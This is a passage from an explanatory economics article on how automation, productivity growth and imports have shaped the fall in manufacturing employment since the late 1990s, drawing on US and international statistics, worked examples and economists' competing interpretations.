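# Automation, trade and the decline of manufacturing employment since the late 1990s, and what it did to low-skill wages

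## What a decline in manufacturing employment means, and where it has happened

Manufacturing employment is the number of people who work in factories and other workplaces whose main business is making goods. Since the late 1990s it has fallen steeply in several rich countries. The United States had about 17 million manufacturing jobs in 2000 and about 12.7 million now, and Germany and Japan have lost factory jobs too. Manufacturing employment grew for years in China and South Korea over the same period. World factory output has kept rising. Factory output per person, after inflation, grew by about 18% between 2015 and 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, while the share of the world's workers in manufacturing fell from 14.3% to 13.7%.

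The world now makes more goods per person with a slightly smaller share of its workforce. Economists have mostly attributed the decline in manufacturing employment to machines or imports, and they still disagree about how much each contributed. Part of that disagreement is about whether "decline" refers to the number of factory workers, their share of all workers, or manufacturing's share of national income. These have moved at different times and sometimes in opposite directions. Economists call a lasting fall in either of the two shares deindustrialisation, so a country can deindustrialise in one sense and not in the other.

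### Terms

"Manufacturing" has a narrower meaning in statistics than in everyday speech. The United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) sorts all economic activity into lettered sections. Manufacturing is section C in the current version and was section D in the previous one, according to Our World in Data's *Manufacturing jobs as a share of total employment*. Mining, electricity and water supply have their own sections, so a figure for "industry" usually covers more than a figure for manufacturing.

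A job counts as manufacturing if the workplace is mainly a manufacturing one, whatever the worker does there. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its monthly jobs release, *The Employment Situation* (2026), classifies each establishment (a single site, such as a plant or an office) by its principal activity. A payroll clerk at a car plant is therefore a manufacturing worker, while a technician who repairs machines in the same plant every day for an outside maintenance firm probably isn't. In October 2026 the bureau counted 12.7 million manufacturing jobs but only 8.2 million people in production occupations, some of whom work outside manufacturing. The two numbers come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough, but at least a third of American manufacturing jobs must belong to engineers, managers, drivers, mechanics and office staff.

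A decline in manufacturing employment can mean a fall in the number of factory workers or a fall in their share of all people in work, and one can begin decades before the other. In the United States, manufacturing's share of private-sector jobs peaked at 35% in 1953, as Houseman (2018) recounts in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, but the number of factory workers kept rising until 1979, when it passed 19 million. The share fell during those years because the workforce as a whole was growing faster. The American decline therefore began 26 years earlier by share than by number, and both dates are valid.

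The manufacturing share of employment depends on who counts as employed. The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which keeps the world series on factory jobs, counts people of working age who did any work for pay or profit during a short reference period of about a week, according to its notes to *Manufacturing employment as a proportion of total employment*. UNIDO publishes the share in two versions because the international conference of statisticians that sets the definitions narrowed the meaning of employment in 2013. The older definition includes farmers who grow food mainly for their own families, while the newer one excludes them. In a country with many subsistence farmers, the newer definition counts fewer people as employed, so the factory share is larger even though the number of factory workers is the same. The series that Our World in Data plots from 2000 onward uses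 the older definition.

Value added is the value of what a factory sells minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. A workshop that sells a table for $100 after spending $60 on timber, varnish, electricity and haulage has added $40. Real value added is value added adjusted for price changes, and labour productivity is real value added per worker or per hour of work. The number of factory workers therefore equals real value added divided by real value added per worker. If real value added grows by 3% a year and real value added per worker by 4%, employment shrinks by about 1%. This relationship is true by definition in every country and year, so it cannot be used to tell whether machines, imports or something else caused a change in employment.

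Most research on the subject defines a low-skill worker as someone with little formal education, usually no more than secondary school. US statistics separate people without a high school diploma from high school graduates who never went to college, and studies differ on whether the second group counts as low-skill. Some economists sort by occupation instead and treat assemblers, packers and cleaners as low-skill regardless of their qualifications. Others rank people by pay and look at the bottom of the ranking. A welder who left school at 18 is low-skill by schooling, skilled by occupation and, in a well-paid car plant, perhaps in the upper half of the wage ranking. If that welder loses the job and ends up in a lower-paid warehouse job, a study that sorts by schooling will find a wage loss among the low-skilled, while one that sorts by pay may find a loss in the middle. Findings about "low-skill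 wages" can therefore seem to conflict when the studies differ only in how they sort workers.

### The world: a falling share, and probably a rising head count

Manufacturing's share of world employment has stayed within a range of about one percentage point since 2000, at roughly one job in seven. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026), using data from UNIDO, puts the share at 14.3% in 2015, 14.1% in 2020, 13.8% in 2022 and 13.7% in 2024. The 2022 figure was the first below 14% since the start of the century. The share peaked at about 14.6% in 2012, though that figure comes from an earlier version of the series, which ran a few tenths of a point above the current one.

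Manufacturing's share of world employment has declined since about 2012, but the number of factory workers almost certainly has not. The share went from 14.3% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2025, so the number of workers would have fallen only if total employment grew by less than about 4.4% (14.3 ÷ 13.7 − 1). The world's population grew by roughly a tenth in those years. Employment growth that slow would have required the proportion of people in work to drop by something like 6%, a decade-long worldwide jobs slump that did not happen. This is an inference from population and not a count of workers, but it is fairly safe.

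Changes in manufacturing output and employment do not match region by region either. Central and Southern Asia had the fastest growth in manufacturing value added per person, 47.9% between 2015 and 2025, but manufacturing's share of employment there fell by one percentage point between 2015 and 2024. In Latin America and the Caribbean, value added per person fell by 16.7%, while the employment share changed by less than a point. The largest drop in the employment share, 1.8 points, was in Australia and New Zealand. UNIDO attributes the decline in the world share to automation, shifting supply chains, sanctions and political tension, among other things, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

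### Where factory jobs went down and where they went up

Although the world share stayed nearly flat, production shifted between countries. High-income countries dominated manufacturing when UNIDO's *International Yearbook of Industrial Statistics* first appeared three decades ago. Middle-income economies, with China at the front, now lead the sector, according to the 2024 edition.

Benedetto's 2018 comparison for the US International Trade Commission, cited by Houseman, covers the five leading manufacturing countries from 1998 to 2014. Factory employment grew significantly in China and South Korea. It fell by almost 9% in Germany and by much more in the United States and Japan, where the percentage declines were similar.

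The ranking of countries changes when population is taken into account. Germany's working-age population fell by 4.8% over the period, so about half of its loss of factory jobs would have happened even if manufacturing had kept employing the same share of working-age Germans. Japan's working-age population fell by more than 9%, while that of the US grew by more than 16%. Relative to working-age population, the fall in US factory jobs was therefore far steeper than Japan's, although the raw percentages look alike. The comparison also stops in 2014, and China's factory workforce has shrunk since, so China can't be treated as a permanent exception to the decline.

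### The American path

The decline in the United States is the most studied, and most estimates of how robots and imports affected factory jobs use American data. Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, a labour research centre in Michigan, measured the earlier changes in the table from one business-cycle peak to the next, which keeps recessions from distorting the comparison. The last row uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

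| Period | Change in manufacturing jobs | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | −1.4 million | −7.4% |
| 1989–2000 | −0.7 million | −4% |
| 2000–2007 | −3.4 million | −20% |
| 2007–2016 | −1.5 million | about −11% |
| December 2025–November 2026 | +0.1 million | +0.9% |

Manufacturing job losses in the 1980s were mainly in steel and other primary metals and in textiles and clothing, but those of the 2000s hit every manufacturing industry. Houseman points out that the recession of 2001 was the first on record after which factories did not take back most of the workers they had shed. Employment rebounded only slightly after the recession of 2008–2009. Between 2000 and 2016 the country lost nearly 5 million manufacturing jobs, more than 28% of the total, and between 2000 and 2014 the number of manufacturing establishments fell by more than 78,000, or 22%.

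Manufacturing employment can decline without layoffs. Dicandia (2026), in *Trends in Manufacturing in the United States*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, traces the sector's falling share of employment to fewer workers entering it. The people affected are mostly younger workers who never held a factory job and take other work instead, so they don't appear in counts of layoffs. The large-scale plant closures of the early 2000s did put people out of work, so both mechanisms have contributed to the decline.

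Manufacturing employment fell to a recent low of 12.58 million jobs in December 2025, according to *All Employees, Manufacturing*, a series in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The November 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a gain of 13,000 jobs over the month and 117,000 since that low. The total is now about 12.7 million, roughly 8% of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The 117,000 jobs gained replace about one in forty of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2016.

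The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because these figures are estimates from a sample. The sample covered 17% of manufacturing jobs in March 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau revises each month's figure twice as more employers reply, and once a year it adjusts the series to match the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance (*CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). In August 2026 its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) put the next correction at −67,000 manufacturing jobs, or −0.5%, as of March 2026. The official series will not reflect this until February 2027. If the correction stands, the November total is nearer 12.63 million. The 117,000 gain would shrink by less than 67,000, because the bureau spreads each year's error back over the preceding months, which would also reduce the December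 low.

The preliminary corrections for the two previous years were also downward, removing 115,000 manufacturing jobs in 2024 and 95,000 in 2025, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million*. Preliminary corrections can change (for all nonfarm jobs in March 2025, the first estimate was −911,000 and the final one −862,000), but three downward ones in a row are a reason to treat a small upturn with caution. The economist Menzie Chinn also urges caution in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), because the separate series from the payroll company ADP is essentially flat and even the official figures show that production workers' jobs have barely recovered. Any growth therefore does not seem to be among the factory workers with the least schooling.

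### Factory workers who do not count as factory workers

Some people who work in factories are counted as service workers. American statistics classify jobs by the employer's main activity, so a temporary worker on an assembly line who is employed by a staffing agency is counted under professional and business services. Similarly, when a manufacturer contracts out its cleaning, canteen or security, those jobs move from manufacturing to services in the statistics, even if the same people keep working at the same factory.

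Measured manufacturing employment fell by about 700,000 between 1989 and 2000, while the number of agency workers at manufacturers rose by an estimated one million. Dey, Houseman and Polivka calculated in 2012 that counting those workers in manufacturing would turn the 4% fall in employment into a 1.3% rise. Houseman also cites an estimate by Berlingieri that domestic outsourcing of all kinds accounts for a quarter of manufacturing's decline between 1948 and 2002.

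Outsourcing can also inflate measured productivity. Suppose a plant with 100 workers adds $10 million of value a year, or $100,000 per worker, and replaces ten of them with agency staff at $50,000 each. The agency's bill counts as a purchased service, so value added falls to $9.5 million, while the official workforce falls to 90. Value added per worker rises by more than 5%, to about $105,600, even though production at the plant has not changed. An economist who saw only the published figures might well attribute the rise to better machines.

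Manufacturers went on outsourcing after 2000, but Houseman judges that it played a relatively small part in the job losses. Manufacturing employment fell by 3.4 million in seven years, with plants closing across every industry, and reclassifying jobs can hardly explain that. Correcting for outsourcing matters most for the 1990s. It makes that decade look better and the break around 2000 look sharper.

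Comparing a 1997 manufacturing employment figure from an old yearbook with a current one will also show some job losses that never happened, because the classification of industries has changed. Until the late 1990s, American agencies used the Standard Industrial Classification, which counted newspaper and book publishers as manufacturers. The North American Industry Classification System replaced it between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, depending on the data series, and moved publishers to the information sector while keeping printers in manufacturing. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 336,000 printing jobs in manufacturing and 880,000 publishing jobs outside it, though the second number includes software publishers, which never belonged to manufacturing. The international classification, ISIC, also moved publishing out of manufacturing in the revision that changed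 manufacturing from section D to section C.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, has rebuilt its employment series on one consistent classification back to 1947, and most of Houseman's analysis uses that series. But the US household survey that provides the figures on workers' schooling and occupations adopted a new industry classification in January 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the survey's industry figures from that year on are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

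## Manufacturing's share of GDP, and whether productivity growth explains the lost jobs

The share of the world's workers employed in factories has fallen since 2015, while factory output per person has risen. Whether factories have also become a smaller part of the world economy depends on which prices one uses to measure it.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by all producers in a country in a year. Manufacturing's nominal share of GDP is factory value added as a percentage of GDP, both in that year's prices, so it measures how much of the country's income factories earn. Its real share is the same percentage calculated with the prices of one base year for every year, so it measures how much factories produce compared with other producers.

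Suppose a country makes only shirts and haircuts, and that cloth and scissors cost nothing. In one year it produces 200 shirts at $10 and 400 haircuts at $20. Shirts bring in $2,000 out of $10,000, so manufacturing has 20% of GDP. Twenty years later the country produces 300 shirts and 600 haircuts, 50% more of each. A shirt still costs $10, but a haircut now costs $30. Shirts bring in $3,000 out of $21,000, so manufacturing's nominal share has fallen to 14.3%. At the old prices the same output is worth $3,000 in shirts and $12,000 in haircuts, so the real share is still 20%. The nominal share fell only because haircuts became more expensive.

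The change in a real share is informative, but its level means little by itself because it depends on the base year. At the later year's prices, shirts would have been 14.3% of output in both years.

### The two shares since the late 1990s

Manufacturing's nominal share of GDP has fallen worldwide and has fallen further in rich countries. The table uses World Bank data reprinted by other sites. The 1997 world figure comes from IndexMundi's *World*, the US data and the 2024 world figure from the software vendor Cargoson, and the data for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from Macrotrends' *OECD members Manufacturing Output 1997-2025*.

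| | Nominal share of GDP, 1997 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 18.9% | 15% (2024) |
| OECD members | 18.1% | 13.3% (2021) |
| United States | 16.1% | 10% (2024) |

Most of the fall came early. The OECD share dropped by 3 percentage points between 1997 and 2007 but by only 0.9 points between 2010 and 2021. The world share was already down to 15.4% in the recession year 2009. Higher oil and metal prices probably explain part of the early drop, since mining is a separate sector and a rise in its prices shrinks manufacturing's nominal share even if factory sales stay the same.

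Manufacturing's share of GDP has changed differently across the other leading manufacturing countries. Factshot's *How large is the manufacturing sector?*, another reprint of World Bank data, gives the latest share as 24.9% in China and 18.0% in Germany, and Factshot puts South Korea at 26.6%. Writing for SSTI, an American innovation-policy group, Gowder describes regular declines since 1997 in China, Germany and the United States and a fairly steady share in Japan. Yet Japan lost factory jobs at about the American rate between 1998 and 2014, so a country's factories can evidently keep their share of national income while shedding workers.

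At 2015 prices, manufacturing's share of world GDP rose from 16.3% in 2015 to 16.7% in 2023, according to UNIDO. Its share of world employment fell slightly over the same years.

Whether manufacturing's real share of world GDP also held up before 2015 depends on the database. In *Manufacturing Employment, International Trade, and China*, a paper for a Moroccan think tank, Ait Ali and Dadush (2019) calculate that world factory output grew by 7.6% a year after inflation from 2001 to 2008, and by 4.7% a year from 2008 to 2014. UN figures they cite in a footnote give 5.7% and 2.1%, still faster than the rest of the economy. The World Bank growth rates listed on IndexMundi work out at about 3.4% and 0.9% a year, and world GDP certainly grew by more than 0.9% a year after 2008. The databases cover different countries and correct for inflation differently. The claim that factory output has kept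 pace with world GDP is therefore fair on the UN's numbers but doubtful on the World Bank's.

UN Statistics Division figures for 2015 to 2024 show manufacturing's share of GDP falling by 2.82 percentage points in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1.46 in sub-Saharan Africa and 1.06 in Australia and New Zealand. The share changed by no more than one point in the world as a whole and in most other regions. The World Bank's *Goal 9*, which documents the indicator, specifies constant prices for both manufacturing value added and GDP, so cheaper goods cannot explain Latin America's drop. The quantity of goods produced there fell relative to the rest of the economy. In the least developed countries, the real share rose from 12% to 14.5% between 2015 and 2023, while manufacturing's share of employment stayed at 7.7%.

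A few of the highest nominal shares have little to do with factory employment. Puerto Rico leads the World Bank ranking at 44.1%, and Ireland is second in Factshot's list of countries with recent data, at 29.6%. Both host large drug companies, which probably book profits there for tax reasons. Ait Ali and Dadush point out that in industries such as pharmaceuticals, physical production adds little value compared with research and marketing, yet all of that value counts as manufacturing if the firm is classified as a manufacturer. Conversely, a manufacturer that moves production abroad could double its sales while contributing less to its home country's factory output, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *GDP Share of Manufacturing, Selected Countries, 1970-2021*.

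### The rise and fall of the share as countries grow richer

Over a longer period, manufacturing's share usually rises and then falls as a country's income per person grows. Poor households spend most of their money on food, and most of a poor country's workers grow it. As incomes rise, families buy clothes, furniture, bicycles and refrigerators, and workers leave farms for factories. As incomes rise further, families spend more of each additional dollar on services such as health care, schooling, travel and meals out.

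In the United States, manufacturing's shares of private-sector GDP and jobs both peaked in 1953, at 33% and 35%, and had fallen to 13% and just under 10% by 2016, according to Houseman. In Britain, manufacturing's share of all jobs peaked at 32% in 1961. In Indonesia, its share of nominal GDP rose from 13.4% in 1983 to 32.0% in 2002, then fell to 19.0% in 2024, according to TheGlobalEconomy's Indonesia page. Figures for most developing countries are uncertain because factory surveys are infrequent and statisticians extrapolate from old ones, according to the World Bank's notes on Our World in Data.

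In many countries that industrialised later, manufacturing's share of employment peaked at a lower level, and at a lower income, than in earlier industrialisers. Dani Rodrik calls this premature deindustrialisation. Ait Ali and Dadush, drawing on work by Robert Lawrence, put the peak share in China, South Africa and Brazil at between 15% and 19%.

The hump does not explain why factories lose workers once a country is rich, because it would appear whether the cause was technology, taste or the movement of production to poorer countries.

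### The productivity argument

Many economists explain the downhill side by productivity. William Baumol set out the core of the argument in 1967. He divided the economy into activities in which technology keeps raising output per worker and activities in which the labour is more or less the product. His example of the latter was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform and always will. Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides built the idea into a full model of economic growth in 2007. It rests on three premises:

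1. Output per worker grows faster in factories than in services.
2. Workers can move between the two, so wages rise at about the same pace in both. The cost of making a good therefore falls relative to the cost of providing a service, and competition passes this on to buyers as a lower relative price.
3. Buyers respond to cheaper goods by buying more of them, but less than in proportion.

If all three hold, factory sales grow more slowly than output per factory worker, and factories need fewer workers relative to services. Economists often compare this with farming. Tractors and fertiliser greatly raised harvests per farmer, but people could eat only so much more, so most farmers had to find other work.

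The third premise decides the outcome. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is 0.5, a 10% fall in price raises purchases by about 5%. With wages rising equally in both sectors, the relative price of goods falls at the rate of the factories' productivity advantage, and the arithmetic reduces to one line:

*yearly change in factory jobs relative to service jobs = (elasticity − 1) × productivity advantage*

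If manufacturing productivity grows 3% a year faster than productivity in services, goods become 3% cheaper each year relative to services. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 1.5% more of them. Each worker makes 3% more, so factories can meet the extra demand with 1.5% fewer workers. Over 20 years that compounds to a 26% loss of jobs (0.985 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.739).

| Price elasticity of demand | Yearly change in goods bought | Yearly change in factory jobs | After 20 years |
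|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −3% | −46% |
| 0.5 | +1.5% | −1.5% | −26% |
| 1 | +3% | none | none |
| 1.5 | +4.5% | +1.5% | +35% |

With the same machines and the same gain in output per worker, employment falls by a quarter in one row and rises by a third in another. Houseman explains that productivity growth does not by itself reduce employment, because it lowers prices and raises wages, and both stimulate demand. Whether productivity growth explains the lost factory jobs therefore also depends on how much consumers increased their spending on manufactured goods in response.

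The table shows factory jobs relative to service jobs. In a country whose workforce grows by 1.5% a year, a relative decline of 1.5% a year leaves the number of factory workers roughly constant while their share of all jobs falls. Something similar happened in the United States between 1953 and 1979, when the share of jobs in factories fell while the number rose.

The model also predicts that manufacturing's nominal share of GDP should fall along with its employment share, because spending on goods relative to services changes by the same (elasticity − 1) × advantage as jobs do. The real share should rise, because people buy more goods relative to services, though not enough more to keep the other two shares from falling. The world as a whole has fitted this prediction fairly well since 2015, with a slightly higher real share and a lower employment share. Latin America has not, because its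 real share fell.

Ngai and Pissarides rely on prices alone. Other economists add that as people grow richer, they shift their spending towards services even if relative prices don't change. *US Employment Deindustrialization* (Lawrence and Edwards 2013) uses both effects, and attributes the decline in all advanced economies to rapid productivity growth combined with demand that responds little to higher incomes or lower prices.

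### Does productivity grow faster in factories?

In most countries, productivity has grown faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. Ait Ali and Dadush compared manufacturing with the whole economy in the 43 countries that had more than a million factory workers in 2001, which together have about 91% of the world's factory employment. Productivity gains in the whole economy were on average 40% lower than in manufacturing. Productivity grew faster in the rest of the economy in 11 of the 43 countries, including China, Indonesia, Thailand, Bangladesh and Viet Nam. These five are among the fastest industrialisers, and their farms and services were modernising at the same time as their factories.

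Houseman undermined American evidence that had looked equally strong. In the published figures, real factory output grew at 97% of the rate for the whole private sector from 1979 to 2000. Factory jobs fell over that period while private employment grew, so output per worker must have risen much faster in factories. Houseman then removed the computer and electronics industry from both the factory and private-sector figures.

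| Period | Real factory output growth as a percentage of private-sector growth, as published | The same, without the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

Between 1977 and 2016, the computer industry always accounted for less than 15% of factory value added, but its measured real output rose by 19,257%. Output in the rest of manufacturing rose by 45%, and in the private sector without computers by 169%. The computer figure reflects better machines as well as any change in the number made, because statisticians adjust prices for quality. If buyers will pay 15% more for a new model with greater speed and memory, 100 of the new machines count as 115 of the old. Houseman thinks the agencies are right to make this adjustment, but she objects to what people infer from the total. The country may well have been making fewer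 computers, since much of the production moved to Asia.

Excluding the computer industry also shrinks manufacturing's lead in productivity growth. Baily and Bosworth, in a 2014 study cited by Houseman, found that without computers, output per worker grew at virtually the same rate in manufacturing as in the private sector over every period they examined between 1987 and 2011. Houseman, using later data, still finds somewhat faster growth in manufacturing. The premise that productivity grows faster in manufacturing therefore holds comfortably for the United States before 1979 but only weakly after.

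Quality improvements can still cost jobs, a point Houseman passes over a little quickly. She is right that a 2010 computer does not take fewer workers to build than a 2000 computer. But if a better washing machine lasts twice as long, households will buy fewer of them, and the factory will need fewer workers even if it installs no new machines. Productivity growth can therefore reduce employment without automation if goods give buyers more for the same labour and buyers respond by purchasing fewer units. This is doubtful for computers, since businesses and households bought many more of them as they improved, but more plausible for cars.

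*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, supports Houseman on one point and opposes her on another. It measures total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs, not just labour. A few computer-related industries account for nearly all the measured TFP growth in manufacturing since 1987, and for nearly all the decline in that growth after 2000. The paper then compares consumer prices with the producer and import prices that statisticians use to convert factory sales into real output. In industries whose products change quickly, consumer prices show less inflation, which suggests that the standard figures miss some improvements in quality. The paper estimates that the published numbers understate TFP growth by 1.4 percentage points a year in durable goods, such as cars and machinery, and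 by 0.3 points in other goods. If that is correct, productivity really has grown faster in American factories than in services, and the gains extend beyond the computer industry, where the published figures mainly show them.

### Do goods get cheaper, and do people buy enough more of them?

As the productivity premise implies, the published American price index for manufacturing has risen more slowly than the index for the private sector since about 1980. Computers again account for most of the gap. Their measured prices have been falling since the late 1960s and fell steeply in the 1990s. Houseman finds that without computers the two indexes show similar trends, apart from somewhat lower inflation in manufacturing in the early 1980s and early 2000s. The Philadelphia estimate, if it holds, would also restore some of the relative price fall that disappears when computers are excluded.

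The productivity argument is weakest on demand after 2000. It requires Americans' real consumption of manufactured goods to grow more slowly than their consumption of services, as happened before 2000. Since then, consumption of goods has grown faster, which Houseman attributes to the flood of cheap imports. American factories lost a fifth of their workers while Americans were buying more goods, many of them from abroad.

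Ait Ali and Dadush find that world demand for goods has grown about as fast as GDP or faster, and that demand is sluggish only in the advanced countries. As a result, world factory employment rose by 63 million between 2001 and 2014, to 466 million, with most of the net gain in China.

The simple model leaves out trade by assuming that a country consumes what it makes. In reality, a South Korean factory that raises its productivity can lower its price and take customers from a Japanese or American one. People may not want many more refrigerators when refrigerators get cheaper, but they will readily switch to the cheaper of two. Demand for one country's goods is therefore more elastic than demand for those goods overall, and its elasticity can easily be above 1. Faster productivity growth can then add factory jobs in that country and remove them from its competitors. The model's argument works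 for the world, or for a country that trades little, but does not carry over to a single exporter.

Even on the published American figures, falling prices cannot fully explain why factory employment lagged. Between 1977 and 2016, it grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private-sector employment, and Houseman attributes 85% of that gap, or about 2.1 points, to faster productivity growth. If shoppers had bought no extra goods as prices fell (an elasticity of zero), the gap would have been only those 2.1 points. Something other than falling prices must therefore have held back sales from American factories, and the candidates are a shift of spending towards services as incomes rose and a shift of purchases towards imports.

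### Why an accounting identity cannot show cause

Much of the case for productivity rests on a sum of this kind. Because jobs equal output divided by output per worker, the gap between job growth in the private sector and job growth in factories always splits into two pieces:

*gap in job growth = shortfall in factory output growth + factories' lead in productivity growth*

In the published data for 1977 to 2016, output accounts for 15% of the gap and productivity for 85%. Without the computer industry, output accounts for 61% and productivity for 39%. Houseman presents the second split mainly to cast doubt on the first as evidence that automation caused the job losses, since removing one modest industry makes output the larger factor.

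The deeper problem is that, even with perfect data, this method can attribute jobs lost to imports to productivity growth. In an invented example, a country has two furniture plants with 100 workers each. One does careful handwork and adds $5 million of value a year, or $50,000 per worker. The other is highly mechanised and adds $15 million, or $150,000 per worker. Cheap imports then close the first plant, while the second is unchanged. Employment halves, output falls by a quarter, from $20 million to $15 million, and output per worker rises by half, from $100,000 to $150,000. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, and applying this identity in logarithms, so that the parts add up, attributes 58% of the lost jobs to productivity and 42% to lower output. Yet imports caused all of the losses, and neither plant installed new machinery.

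Something close to this happened in the American furniture industry. Houseman describes a 2011 study by Holmes of makers of wooden bedroom and dining-room furniture, which takes a lot of skilled handwork. Between 1997 and 2007 most of the large plants closed and employment halved as imports from China and elsewhere in Asia surged. Holmes investigated two very large plants that survived. One had mechanised the finishing and made ready-to-assemble furniture, leaving the most labour-intensive step to the customer. The other imported all of its wooden furniture from China. Both practices would raise the industry's measured productivity.

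The car industry's figures are distorted in a different way. From 2000 to 2007 the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5% a year, while the industry's real value added grew by about 3.5% a year. Real value added counts improvements in quality as extra output, and manufacturers were also moving parts and assembly work to Mexico and Canada. In a widely cited 2017 report, Hicks and Devaraj of Ball State University applied a version of the identity to the industry and attributed 93% of its job losses to productivity. For computers and electronics they arrived at 3.9 million jobs "not filled due to productivity" between 2000 and 2010, more than five times the number the industry actually lost, a result Houseman reasonably calls absurd.

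The same point applies to Houseman's numbers. Factory output outside the computer industry grew by 1.4% a year between 2000 and 2007, the same rate as between 1979 and 2000. But factory jobs fell by 20% in those seven years, against about 11% in the previous 21. Output per worker therefore grew by about 2% a year before 2000 and more than 4% after it, though this calculation is rough because the job figures include computer makers. If productivity growth is read as automation, machines could seem to have been replacing workers twice as fast as before, even with computer output excluded. The furniture and car examples suggest another explanation, in which the most labour-intensive plants closed and the most labour-intensive steps moved abroad. The identity fits both explanations equally well. Choosing between them takes other evidence, such as which plants bought machines and which faced imports.

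### The case that productivity and demand still explain most of the loss

Those who favour the productivity argument can reply with evidence that does not depend on American computer statistics. Manufacturing's share of employment has fallen in every advanced economy, including those with large surpluses in goods trade. Lawrence and Edwards put great weight on this, because the surplus countries should have escaped the decline if imports were the main cause. Germany has huge exports but has still lost factory jobs, and manufacturing's share of its GDP has fallen too.

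This argument is good on the long decline in the share but weaker on the sudden American losses after 2000, because a force common to all rich countries can't easily explain why one of them lost a fifth of its factory jobs in seven years. Lawrence and Edwards partly meet the objection by pointing to slow growth in total American employment during that decade, which would have reduced factory jobs too. They grant that the labour embodied in the US trade deficit in manufactured goods is significant, and expect that the number of factory jobs can rise for a while in a strong recovery, but they doubt that the long-run trend will reverse. In *Behind the Curve*, published eleven years later, Lawrence (2024) names technological change, spending patterns and trade as forces common to all countries.

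Ait Ali and Dadush extend the reply beyond rich countries. They split the growth of world factory employment into the parts due to productivity, final demand (purchases by households, governments and investors) and the services manufacturers buy from other sectors. Trade adds nothing to the world total, since one country's export is another's import.

| | 2001–2008 | 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | −6.3 | −3.7 |
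| Final demand for goods | +9.4 | +5.7 |
| Purchases from and sales to other sectors | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Growth in world factory jobs, % a year | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Productivity growth took away the equivalent of about 284 million jobs over the 13 years, and demand more than made up for the loss. Ait Ali and Dadush call this figure purely notional, since people would have had less income to spend on goods without the productivity growth. They also looked more closely at five countries at different stages of development, including China and the United States, and found that productivity mattered far more for factory employment in each than the change in the trade balance.

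These results have the same weakness as the identity, as Ait Ali and Dadush more or less acknowledge by calling the exercise an accounting of proximate drivers. Their calculation for the United States would count a closed furniture plant mostly under productivity. The size of the productivity term also depends on the output data. In their data, world factory output grew by 7.6% a year before the financial crisis. With the World Bank growth rates, which average about 3.4%, the productivity term for 2001–2008 would shrink from 6.3 to roughly 2.1 points a year. It would still be larger than the growth in jobs, but no longer far larger than every other term.

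Recent studies disagree. Bernstein and Posthumus (2025), in *What We Can Learn from the Long History of Manufacturing Employment*, attribute the American losses largely to a decline in domestic output, a view closer to Houseman's than to Lawrence's. Escaith (2026), in *Trade, Global Outsourcing and (de)industrialisation, 1995−2019*, gives more weight to demand, using tables that trace the flow of goods and services between industries and countries. Escaith, a former chief statistician of the World Trade Organization, set out to find the effects of outsourcing but came to treat it as secondary or ambiguous. He finds that foreign suppliers displacing local ones played no significant role in the advanced economies taken together. However, he also cites a 2022 study of the G7 countries by Lábaj and Majzlíková, which concludes that moving production abroad was the main driver between 2000 and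 2014. He concludes that deindustrialisation has different causes in different places, which seems plausible given the Japanese, German and Latin American figures.

### The slowdown in American factory productivity

Productivity growth in American manufacturing has slowed, which should have eased the job losses somewhat if faster productivity growth had been steadily causing them. Published factory output was about the same in 2016 as in 2007, while factory jobs fell by about 11%, so output per worker grew by only about 1.3% a year. Excluding the computer industry, factory output fell by more than 6% over the same period. In September 2026, Dicandia still described productivity growth in the sector as having slowed.

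Economists disagree about whether the measured slowdown in productivity growth is real. Lawrence (2017), in *Recent US Manufacturing Employment*, argues that it is, citing spending patterns in the United States and elsewhere. His reasoning is presumably that if goods had been getting much cheaper in ways the statisticians missed, households with inelastic demand would have spent a rapidly shrinking share of their budgets on them. He adds that fears of robots displacing large numbers of factory workers had so far appeared misplaced. The Philadelphia working paper instead attributes much of the apparent weakness to faulty price indexes.

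Employment data fit Lawrence's reading better than one might expect. The United States has about as many factory workers now as in 2016, which follows arithmetically when manufacturing's productivity advantage is close to zero and the workforce grows slowly. But manufacturing's share of employment has kept falling. A small productivity advantage cannot explain that, so imports and a shift of demand towards services are likelier causes.

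Manufacturing productivity growth appears to have picked up again. Labour productivity rose by 3.2% in manufacturing in the first quarter of 2026, against 0.3% in nonfarm business, according to the Quad Cities Chamber's *Weekly Economic Trends and Indicators* (2026), a local business group's digest of the official release. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* describes growth over the past year as promising. Quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and statisticians had already revised the manufacturing figure down from 3.6%. But the gap of 2.9 points is close to the 3% advantage in the worked example. If it lasted, and demand for American goods had an elasticity of 0.5, factories would lose about 1.5% of their jobs a year relative to services. With an elasticity of 1.5, which is possible for a country that wins export orders, they would add jobs.

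## How automation displaces workers, and how it differs from productivity growth

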